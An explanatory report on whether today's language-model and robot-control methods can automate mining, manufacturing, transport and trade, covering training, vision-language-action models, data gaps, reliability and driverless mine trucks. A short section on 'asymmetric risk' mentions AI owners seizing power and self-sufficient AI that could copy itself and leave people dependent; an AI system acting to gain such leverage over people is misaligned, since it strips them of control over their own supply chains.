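# Can current AI methods automate mining, manufacturing, transport and trade before progress stalls?

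## The question and the terms it uses

Automating the physical economy means shifting work in mines, factories, freight and shops from people to machines. This began long before artificial intelligence (AI). Language models are newer. They are neural networks that developers train first to predict text, and now often images and actions, and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. As of late 2026, language models do much of the work that people used to do at a computer. Digging ore or unloading a truck also requires a machine that acts on physical things, and nobody yet knows whether the methods behind today's models can control enough of these machines before those methods stop improving.

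That question has three parts. Can current methods do the work fast and accurately enough for a mine or a warehouse? Will companies deploy them widely, given what robots cost, what the law allows and how fast factories can build the machines? And will progress stall before superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks? If superintelligence came soon, it would probably remove many remaining obstacles by designing better robots and the plants that build them. If progress stalls early, any further automation has to come from systems much like the present ones.

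These questions can have different answers. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over most office work from 2027 and humanoid robots can do nearly any manual task by the end of 2028, yet no superintelligence has appeared by 2035. In this scenario, self-driving trucks match average human drivers in most places by autumn 2027, but the job remains on long-haul routes because safety rules still require a person in the cab. Robots also keep improving for two years after AI's ability to solve hard, novel problems levels off, so physical skill could keep advancing after reasoning stalls. The scenario illustrates these possibilities but is not evidence that they will happen. Its forecast that the most able few per cent of people would stay ahead of the models already looks wrong.

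### How developers train a language model

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In nearly all current models the weights form a transformer, a network design in which the calculation for each word can draw on all the words before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers split an enormous quantity of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the network the start of a passage, and have it output a probability for every token that could come next. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training software calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, shifts all of them slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

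To predict text with low error, a network must learn more than grammar. Predicting the last figure in a worked calculation, or the next step in a repair manual, requires some internal equivalent of the arithmetic or the machine. But a pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores each one.

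Suppose a model writes eight versions of a program and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common training method weights each attempt by its score minus that average, so each passing version gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes the choices in the passing versions more likely and the choices in the failures less likely. Over many tasks, the model learns to write out long chains of reasoning, check its own results and try again after errors, because attempts with those features score better.

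The grader can be a person, another model or a program. Reinforcement learning goes fastest where a program can grade thousands of attempts a minute, as it can with computer code and mathematics. Stacking crates is much less suited to this because each physical attempt takes seconds and can break the crates. Developers of robot control models have had to find ways around these problems.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools toward a goal, without a person approving each step. Software gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a company's stock database. The model outputs a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. An agent responsible for keeping a warehouse supplied with packing tape could check the stock, compare suppliers, place an order and correct the order if the supplier rejects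 it. A person or machine would still have to carry the delivered tape into the warehouse.

"The current paradigm" means large pretrained transformer models that developers improve by reinforcement learning and run as agents. It includes vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Classical automation means machines that run on fixed programs, maps and narrow perception systems, with no language model. Much of the automation in mines and car plants is classical. A driverless haul truck that follows a surveyed route shows that a mine can do without drivers, but it is not evidence about language models. A successful robot trial also does not show that the robot is in routine use.

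### Stalls, slumps and winters

People who predict that the AI boom will end often have different endings in mind. A capability stall is a period of years in which the best AI systems don't get much better. An investment slump is a sharp fall in the money going into AI, whether or not the systems keep improving. An AI winter is several years of less funding for AI research and less interest in it. The field went through two long winters in the twentieth century. A winter can follow a stall, a slump or both.

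A stall, a slump and a winter can also each happen alone. Suppose the world spends $1,000 billion a year on AI, with $900 billion going to data centres and robots and $100 billion to research. If the best models stop improving for five years but spending continues because the existing models are profitable, that is a stall without a slump or a winter. If lenders become worried and total spending halves within a year, but laboratories protect their research budgets and the models keep improving, that is a slump alone. If customers are content with the models they have, so that research funding falls to $30 billion for several years while robot purchases grow to fill the gap, that is a winter without a slump. The remaining researchers might still make steady progress, in which case there is no stall either.

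These endings affect physical automation differently. In a stall, the machines stop becoming more capable, but companies can still buy more of them. A slump reduces purchases first, because robots, like data centres, need capital up front.

### The size of the four sectors

Mining, manufacturing, transport and trade extract, make, move and sell physical goods, and each depends on the others. For example, a mine needs spare parts from factories, and a factory needs ore, freight and buyers. In the third quarter of 2025, these sectors produced 26.6% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). The same goods also pass through or rely on farming, construction and utilities, which added another 6.7%. The table lists the output figures alongside payroll jobs in July 2026 from Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary*, which groups trade and transport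 with utilities.

| US sector | Value added, Q3 2025 ($ billion, annual rate) | Share of GDP | Share of payroll jobs, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining (jobs include logging) | 379 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Manufacturing | 2,951 | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Transport and warehousing | 1,034 | 3.3% | in the group below |
| Wholesale trade | 1,955 | 6.3% | in the group below |
| Retail trade | 1,943 | 6.2% | in the group below |
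| Trade, transport and utilities as a group | 5,410 | 17.4% | 18.1% |

A sector's value added is its sales minus the cost of the goods and services it bought from others. The sectors' shares of the economy vary by country. Manufacturing has a larger share in China and Germany than in the United States, and mining has a larger share in Australia and Chile.

Most of the jobs in these sectors are in trade and transport. Trade, transport and utilities together have 28.7 million payroll jobs, compared with 12.7 million in manufacturing and 0.6 million in mining and logging. Revelio Labs (2026), a private data company, estimated 6.0 million jobs in wholesale trade and 0.6 million in utilities for October 2026, which leaves roughly 22 million in shops, freight and warehouses. Payroll counts omit the self-employed, including many independent truckers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 9.8 million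 self-employed workers across all industries in 2025, out of 170.3 million jobs.

Mining, by contrast, employs few people for the value it adds. Dividing the output figures by the job figures gives about $600,000 of value added a year for each mining job, compared with about $230,000 in manufacturing and about $190,000 in the trade and transport group. Machines and mineral deposits already account for much of what a mine produces, so even complete automation of American mining would free few workers. The sector is important because of the materials it supplies.

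An industry's share of GDP in dollars is a poor guide to its physical activity. Mining's share of US GDP was 2.9% in mid-2008, 0.7% in the spring of 2020 and 1.4% at the start of 2026, according to *Value Added by Industry* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. Changes in oil and gas prices explain much of this variation. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, mining prices rose at an annual rate of 52% in the first quarter of 2025 and fell at an annual rate of 46% in the second.

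The official transport sector covers mainly firms that carry goods or passengers for hire, so a supermarket chain's own trucks count under retail. Air Freight News reported US Department of Transportation figures that also include in-house fleets and households' own driving. This wider measure of transport was 6.3% of GDP in 2024, nearly twice the official sector's share. Driverless trucks that worked well would therefore save labour in several sectors.

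### How to measure sector automation

Sector automation is the share of a sector's current work hours that are no longer needed to produce its current output. It equals 1 − *H*₁/*H*₀, where *H*₀ is the number of hours the sector works now and *H*₁ is the number it would need to produce the same output with the new machines. *H*₁ includes the hours of everyone who remotely operates, watches, rescues, cleans or repairs the machines, whichever company pays these workers.

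Driverless trucks show why this matters. Suppose a haulage firm runs 100 trucks for ten hours a day, which takes 1,000 hours of driving. It replaces the drivers with remote operators who each watch five trucks, and every truck needs an extra half hour a day of sensor cleaning and repair. The operators work 200 hours and the mechanics 50, so the firm saves 750 of the 1,000 hours. If each operator can watch only one truck, the operators work as many hours as the drivers did, and the mechanics' 50 hours bring the total to 1,050.

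Driving is also only part of the firm's work. If loading, dispatch, ordinary repairs and paperwork take up 40% of its hours, the 750 hours are 45% of the total. If one firm in ten converts its fleet this way, and all the firms are alike, sector automation is 4.5%, although a count of vehicles would put the driverless share at 10%. These numbers are invented, but the two measures generally differ, and the size of the gap depends mostly on how many machines one person can supervise.

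Job totals don't reliably measure automation. US manufacturing employment once reached 19.7 million, by Nevada Workforce's figures, and stood at 12.7 million in July 2026, a fall of 35%. Machines account for part of that fall and factories moving abroad for another part, but the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Job totals can also hide automation. If it makes freight cheaper and customers ship more, employment may hold steady while each delivery takes half the labour. And when a trucking firm buys remote supervision from a software company, a job can disappear from the transport statistics even though someone still does the work. Counting all the hours needed to produce a fixed output avoids these mistakes, but it requires data on supervision and repair, which companies publish less readily than the size of their fleets.

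### Asymmetric risk

The phrase "asymmetric risk" has no standard definition. Investors use it for a bet whose possible loss and possible gain differ greatly in size. Military writers call a conflict asymmetric when a weak side has unconventional means against a strong one. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues use the word in a similar sense when they suggest that lesser technology magnates in their scenario lack "asymmetric tactics" for seizing power. Here the phrase means that one side can harm or abandon the other and lose much less than the other would by doing the same. The two sides are AI systems or their owners, and the people who depend on them.

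Suppose a town gets its food through warehouses and trucks run by one company's AI. Ending the arrangement would lose the company one customer but leave the town's shops empty. As long as the company needs local people to load and repair the trucks, the town can threaten to withhold their labour, but each hour of work that is automated weakens that threat. The imbalance would be greatest with self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could maintain and copy themselves without any people, using their own chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots. The smaller imbalance in the town requires only a supply chain that residents can no longer run themselves, and can arise without superintelligence or hostile intent.

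## How language models are made to control robots

Google introduced the first vision-language-action model, RT-2, in July 2023. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), Google already had a language model, PaLM-E, that could process a picture and write a command such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot turned the command into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the movements directly.

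In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned her name and face from internet text and pictures, and the arm movements from recordings of robots at work. Developers build robot controllers on language models mainly because they then don't need a robot demonstration for every object and every way of wording an instruction.

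### From camera image to movement

π0.7, a model from April 2026, shows how a current system works. Its developer is Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google roboticists co-founded. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a cycle that runs two or three times a second.

The model receives images from up to four cameras: one at the front, one on each wrist and, on some robots, one at the rear. It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, the positions of the robot's joints, and a written prompt. The prompt contains the task ("peel vegetables"), the current subtask ("pick up the peeler"), and a request for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

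A pretrained vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, converts the images and text into tokens and processes them together. A smaller transformer with 860 million weights, the "action expert", takes the results as input and outputs a chunk of 50 future actions. Each action is a set of target positions for the joints. Most of the company's robots accept 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions before the model replaces the rest with a new chunk, which accounts for anything that has moved in the meantime.

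The arm has to keep moving while the model calculates the next commands. During training, the developers therefore simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds, or 12 commands, so the model learns to continue smoothly from a movement already under way.

A much simpler program then drives the motors. For each joint it calculates a turning force

force = *K*₁ × (target position − actual position) − *K*₂ × speed,

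where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are constants. If the elbow is two degrees short of its target, the first term pushes it forward and the second slows it as it arrives. Engineers used controllers of this kind long before language models.

The training goal resembles the one for text. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable in the situations where they occurred. It does this by raising the average of log *p*(**a** | **o**, **c**), where **o** is the recent images and joint positions, **c** is the prompt and **a** is the movements that followed in the recording.

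### Tokens and flow matching

RT-2 took an image and an instruction and output an action as text, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". As Lee explains, three of these numbers set the gripper's position, three set its angle, and the last set how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model output another string. One task could take dozens of rounds.

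Representing actions as tokens lets developers reuse a language model without adding parts to it, but tokens limit precision and are slow to generate. If 256 whole numbers cover one metre, neighbouring positions are about 4 mm apart, which is too coarse for putting a plug in a socket. The model also writes tokens one after another, and a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per action, so a chunk of 50 actions contains 700 numbers. Newer methods compress the chunk into fewer tokens.

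Flow matching produces the whole chunk at once. The program starts with random numbers and shifts them, in a few steps, until they form a plausible movement. To train the network, developers take a recorded movement **a** and random numbers **ε**, and mix them in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

**x** = (1 − *τ*)**ε** + *τ***a**.

During training, the network receives the mixture, the value of *τ* and the information from the cameras and prompt. It must output the direction from the noise to the movement, **a** − **ε**, and its error is the squared distance from that answer. Suppose that a joint should turn to 30 degrees and the random number was −10. Halfway along, the mixture is 10 and the correct output is 40. When the robot is working, the correct angle isn't known in advance. The program starts at −10 and adds a fifth of the network's output at each of five steps. If the output is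 40 every time, each step adds 8 and the program arrives at 30. π0.7 also uses five steps.

The random start is useful because many tasks have more than one good solution. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average movement will hit the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left and others to the right. Diffusion, a closely related method, trains a network to remove noise from a movement step by step and has the same advantage.

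Developers can combine the methods. In π0.7, the vision-language model learns from action tokens and the action expert learns by flow matching. The expert's errors are not used to update the larger model's weights, because learning from tokens is more stable.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

A large model can work out that a dirty pan belongs in the sink, but it may respond too slowly to catch the pan if it slips. Developers therefore divide the work between models. For its GR00T robots, the chip company NVIDIA uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene and a diffusion model to generate the movements. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a version with 2.2 billion weights, of which 1.34 billion are in the vision-language model.

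Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, further separates planning from movement. Its Gemini Robotics 2 family from July 2026 includes a planning model that breaks a task into steps, talks to people, coordinates several robots and can search the web, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. The planner passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which controls the robot's movements. Planning models can sometimes control a robot without this second model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes one that did so by writing code, with no training on robot movements.

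π0.7 has an additional layer between plan and movement. One model writes the next subtask, and an image generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as a gripper closed around the fridge handle. The picture contains details that "open the fridge door" leaves out. The system draws a new one when the subtask changes or after four seconds, compared with a third to half a second for new movements and a fiftieth of a second for motor commands.

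Progress in ordinary language models should help the planner most, but planners still make basic errors. Innovation Post reports that Google's planner identified when to stop or finish an action with 91.3% accuracy, but when it had to place a task's progress in one of five bands, it chose the right band only 57.4% of the time. A robot that misjudges its progress may skip a step or repeat one. Commands from Gemini Robotics 2.5, the November 2026 version, also arrive with a delay because it runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

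### Where the training data comes from

Most of the text needed to train language models already existed, but robot developers need recordings that pair what a robot sees with how it moves, and there were very few of these. The most direct way to make them is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control. According to Lee, workers recorded more than 130,000 tasks for RT-2 on 13 robots over 17 months. That is about 20 a day for each robot. Operators also tend to move slowly because they see the scene imperfectly, feel no resistance and have to cope with a lag. A model trained on their movements will be slow too.

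Recording people's hands is cheaper than recording robots. π0.7 learns partly from video that people filmed from their own point of view. Generalist AI, a robotics company, gives people low-cost wearable devices that record their activities, and had collected over half a million hours of recordings by April 2026, according to its *GEN-1*. The company pretrains its model on these recordings without any robot data, then adapts it to a particular robot and task with about one hour of robot recordings.

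Simulation costs even less, but it works better for walking and flying than for handling objects. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, explains that a grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon now uses camera recordings of a real workspace to generate thousands of simulated attempts, which developers combine with real demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

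Reinforcement learning on real robots lets a model improve on its teachers. Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. π0.7 then learned from recordings of the specialists. It performed about as well as they did, and had more successes per hour at building boxes and folding difficult laundry.

Those recordings included failures, which developers used to discard. Ai and colleagues instead labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, the team trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry data, with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as lower-quality data was added, while those trained without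 them could get worse. Removing the most diverse fifth of the data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

These findings make data cheaper, because a company can train models on a robot's ordinary work, including its errors. Companies can already adapt the models to their own machines. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service for doing this. A robot maker uploads recordings, and the service trains and runs the adapted model on Physical Intelligence's servers.

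### What the models could do in 2026

Success rates vary greatly between tasks. Most of the figures below come from the models' developers. Those for GR00T N1.7 come from *LM-X* (2026), which compares it with a competing model. *LM-X* gives both models the same demonstrations and instructions, but uses robots that were rare or absent in the pretraining data.

| Model and task | Success rate | For comparison | Source |
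|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7: fold shirts on a robot with no folding data | 80% | 80.6% for people steering the same robot | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics 2: screw in a light bulb | 36% | 92% for unscrewing it | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2: close a bin bag | 44% | 40% for a ziplock bag | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2: precise insertion with a simple gripper | 89.6% | 74.2% for general picking and placing | Innovation Post |
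| GR00T N1.7: seven tasks, 20 trials each | 50.7% | 73.5% for LM-X, 36.4% for the older π0.5 | *LM-X* |
| GEN-1: fold boxes | 99% | 81% for its predecessor | Generalist |

The shirt result shows that a skill learned on one robot can be used on another. The recordings came from light arms, but the test used heavier industrial ones, and the model changed its grip from tilted to vertical to suit them. The ten people in the comparison were expert operators with an average of 375 hours' experience, but like the model, they had never folded shirts with this robot before. People folding shirts by hand would have been a much harder standard to match.

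Google's newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, improved on the July figures. In the company's tests, it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than the previous version, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. Even a doubling would raise the success rate on the light bulb task to only 72%. The model succeeded 96% of the time on a narrower job, sorting car parts into trays at two Mercedes-Benz factories. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, told reporters that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News.

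GEN-1 has the highest success rates, but on a small set of tasks. Generalist reports an average of 99%, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for a model without pretraining. The 99% matches the average of three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, including 200 boxes and 1,800 blocks. A model that succeeded 99% of the time would complete 200 boxes in a row in only 13% of attempts, so the true rate is probably higher unless the company picked a lucky run. GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that failed 3% of the time would still do so about once in 14 attempts.

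Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data, so it is not a vision-language-action model in the sense used here. It is evidence that large-scale pretraining works for movement, but not evidence that knowledge from text is necessary.

Robots have also become faster. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for earlier models. But most robots are still slower than people, usually by a factor of three to ten, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI. Robots can make up part of this gap by working longer hours. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in six hours and 40 minutes, while one working at a tenth of human speed does two hours' worth.

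### Unfamiliar places and outside tests

A robot that works only where it was trained needs new training recordings for every site. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. Across their experiments, its success rate often exceeded 90% on tasks from the training data, but fell to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

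It is also hard to establish which tasks count as new to a model. π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it one step at a time, and the developers then used such coaching to train a planner that could replace the person. They had not recorded any robot doing this task, but The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included a public recording of a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Reusing a similar movement is still valuable in a warehouse full of slightly different boxes, but it is weaker evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar trade from instructions alone.

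Models tend to score lower in outside tests, partly because these tests use cheap arms and little data. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on a low-cost arm, with 20 trials per task. All of them moved a pen successfully in 70% to 95% of trials, but none exceeded 10% at sorting objects by colour. π0.5 had the best overall score. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in more than 800 trials in a standard light box. ACT, a small baseline model without language pretraining, scored 18% in familiar conditions and 8% in changed ones.

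*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which robot models coped better with different lighting or backgrounds than with a shifted camera or different starting positions. A factory can bolt its cameras in place and present parts the same way every time, but a building site can't.

Small trials also make rankings easy to misread. A model with a true success rate of 50% will score between 30% and 70% in most sets of 20 trials. To address this, evaluators at seven universities in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) chose their own tasks and compared models in pairs, more than 600 times in all. This ranked the models more accurately than the usual fixed tests. But a buyer can't learn from a ranking how often the best model fails. Rivière and Denain also found that demonstrations in general rarely measured performance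 with new objects or in new places.

### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that general-purpose robots will take longer than their promoters expect because the data to train them doesn't exist. He uses an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material that trained a large vision-language model. As of August 2025, the largest reported set of robot teleoperation data contained about one year of data. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

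Goldberg accepts that large trained models will eventually work best. Until then, he advises combining them with established engineering and putting robots to work on narrow jobs, where they can collect data. Robots from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. As the robots improve, they become useful in more places, where they collect more data.

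Newer datasets are much larger than the one he described. Generalist's half a million hours amount to 57 years. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real movements, or about 11 years. The model scored 57.4% on a demanding set of simulated tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. Not all of these hours are equivalent to teleoperation, since Generalist records people instead of robots. But GEN-1's results suggest that human recordings can replace most of the robot data, at least for simple tasks.

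The remaining gap is about 1,750-fold. Closing it by recording people would take 876 million hours. If 100,000 people wore recording devices for 2,000 hours a year, they would finish in a little over four years, and at $20 an hour their wages would total $17.5 billion. That is expensive but possible, so the size of the gap alone doesn't rule out general-purpose robots. A robot may also need less data than a language model, because a vision-language-action model has already been trained on text and pictures. Variety may be the harder problem. A million hours of folding the same towel would add little, and people are least likely to record the rarest events in a mine or a freight yard.

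### Dexterity and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that robots trained mainly on video will not become dexterous, because video does not record force. When people handle things, their fingers sense pressure and slipping, and they adjust their grip before they see anything move.

Some published results fit his argument. Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A person starting a thread can feel whether it has caught, while a camera often has no clear view of it. Touch may not fully explain the difference, since screwing in a bulb also requires more exact alignment. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that turned a key in a lock without a force sensor. It took about five times as long as a person and was not demonstrated on other locks. The company's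 robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of similarly difficult household tasks.

Robots can still do some fine manipulation without a sense of touch. π0.7 takes in only images and joint positions, yet robots running it can peel vegetables and make espresso. Joint positions give a rough indication of force, because an arm that stops short of its target is probably pressing against something. Through repeated practice, a model can also learn movements that don't need fine sensing, such as sliding a part along an edge until it drops into place.

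Developers are now adding touch. *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025) adds measurements of depth and contact force to GR00T's inputs, and Infobae reports that Google trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on 5,000 hours of touch data. So the same kind of network can learn from touch. But 5,000 hours is only 1% of what Generalist has collected from its wearable devices, and robot hands still need sensors that survive daily use. Brooks's objection is strongest for tasks such as threading, wiring and repair, and weakest for moving boxes.

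### Why small errors matter

A success rate that looks good for one action can be too low for a long job. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

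Error recovery makes long tasks more likely to succeed. If the robot notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failures, the effective success rate of a step rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and repairs nine failures out of ten has an effective rate of 99.9%, so it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. A less reliable robot can reach the same rate by retrying. If each attempt at a step works 90% of the time and the robot gets three independent attempts, it also succeeds at 99.9% of steps, and the retries add only 11% to the number of attempts on average.

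GEN-1 shows some of this ability. When something knocks a washer out of its grip while it sorts car parts, it can put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Retries help only if the robot notices the error and can reverse it, as it can when it drops a box but not when it breaks a bottle. Rivière and Denain point out that cooking is difficult partly because food keeps cooking while the robot corrects itself. Retries also fail if the same cause, such as a badly placed camera, spoils every attempt.

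People can fix the failures that remain, but the time they spend reduces the labour saved. Suppose a robot moves 300 items an hour and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. At 99% reliability, the robot fails three times an hour and needs six minutes of help, so one person can support at most ten robots. At 99.9%, one person could support up to 100.

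## Automation in mining

In some mines, one person already supervises dozens of machines, and mining companies did this without language models. Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, have about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Driverless haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock out of open pits, are the most common automated machines in mining (Singh, 2026, *Autonomous Mining Equipment*).

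### How a driverless haul truck works

Engineers survey the mine's roads and store the courses that trucks may follow, and each truck uses satellite positioning to stay on its assigned course. Rio Tinto's *Automation* describes a central system that tracks the location, speed and direction of every vehicle and guides the trucks through intersections. The system also handles dispatch, assigning each truck to an excavator, crusher or dump, and a crusher can signal that it needs more ore.

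The trucks run inside a gated area, which NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* calls an autonomous operating zone. Any vehicle driven into it needs high-accuracy positioning. When a BBC reporter visited, her driver logged on to the system at the gate and a controller confirmed by radio that the vehicle was visible. The software then surrounded it with a virtual bubble, and trucks slowed or stopped to keep clear. Lasers and radars on the trucks detect obstacles that aren't recorded in the central system, such as a rock fallen from the truck ahead.

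The bubble has to be larger than the distance a truck needs to stop, which is

distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. At 45 km/h, or 12.5 metres a second, a truck that starts braking after one second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 52 metres. If a wet road halves the braking force, it needs 91 metres. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, told the BBC that trucks have lost traction on wet roads and need to become better at detecting moisture.

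Driving is much easier to automate on a closed site than on a public road. The mining company owns the roads, decides who enters and can put a transmitter in every vehicle. The trucks repeat the same routes all day. If a sensor reading is doubtful, a truck can stop, though this loses some production; the BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks stop just because the road was rough. On a public road, nobody can fit a transmitter to every cyclist, and a sudden stop can cause a crash.

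### The number of driverless trucks

The data company GlobalData publishes the most widely used count. The table combines GlobalData's July 2024 and July 2025 figures, reported by the trade publication Mining Technology, with figures from its report *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
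| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

China accounted for 95% of the growth in the last year. Elsewhere the count rose by only 6%, perhaps because mining companies have already converted many of the easiest sites. Rio Tinto's Pilbara fleet is more than 90% autonomous, according to Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*.

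The 2026 total includes trucks that are ready for autonomous operation but may still have drivers, so it could overstate the increase. Even so, growth has been faster than GlobalData expected a year earlier, when it forecast close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030. Other forecasts were too high, including one reported by Tech Edition (2025) of 10,000 trucks in China alone by 2026.

China Energy had the largest fleet of any operator in July 2025, with 509 trucks. Guanghui Energy had 420, all at one coal mine, while BHP had 360 and Rio Tinto 305. By July 2026, Guanghui had the largest fleet, and Yankuang Energy, another Chinese company, had also passed BHP and Rio Tinto. Fortescue, the third large Pilbara miner, had 193 trucks in 2022, according to Mining Technology. Fortescue (2024) announced plans to buy about 360 autonomous battery-electric trucks from Liebherr, but these are arriving slowly.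 Liebherr announced in December 2026 that the first battery-electric truck had started work, and it expects ten to be operating by mid-2027.

These counts are approximate. The BBC put Rio Tinto's Pilbara fleet at more than 360 trucks, well above GlobalData's 305. An official of the China National Coal Association, quoted by LINE Today, counted more than 4,000 autonomous vehicles in China's open-pit coal mines in 2025, about twice GlobalData's figure for that July. Pitts points out in the trade magazine Skillings that suppliers' totals can be higher still because they include every truck shipped, whether or not it is in use.

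Driverless trucks are also concentrated in a few places. Of almost 300 mines with autonomous or remotely operated trucks, loaders or drills, ten have 30% of the machines, according to Mining Technology. Companies can sometimes convert the trucks they already have instead of buying new ones. The Roy Hill iron ore mine converted its entire fleet of 78 trucks, from two manufacturers, and they have moved over 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

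### Output and cost

Driverless trucks gain most of their advantage from working longer, because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 each of its driverless trucks worked 700 hours more than a conventional one, or almost two hours more a day, at 15% lower cost. The head of its Pilbara mines later put the productivity gain at about 15%.

Longer hours can also make up for slower work. At the Heidaigou coal mine in China, driverless trucks are 85% as efficient as human drivers, according to China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025). They therefore need about 18% more hours to move the same amount. If a crewed truck worked 18 hours a day, a driverless one would need a little over 21.

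The China National Coal Association estimates that mines using these systems have reduced operating costs by around 8%, according to Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans*. The association also estimates that 100 driverless trucks save about 40 million yuan a year in drivers' wages, or about $56,000 per truck. Mines that use Komatsu's haulage system report 13% lower maintenance costs, Pitts writes.

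All these figures come from companies and trade bodies with an interest in the result, and mines often improve their roads and scheduling when they automate, so the trucks may not account for all of the improvement. Still, mining companies have kept buying autonomous trucks for nearly two decades. Komatsu introduced its system in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck in April 2026, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*.

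### Accidents

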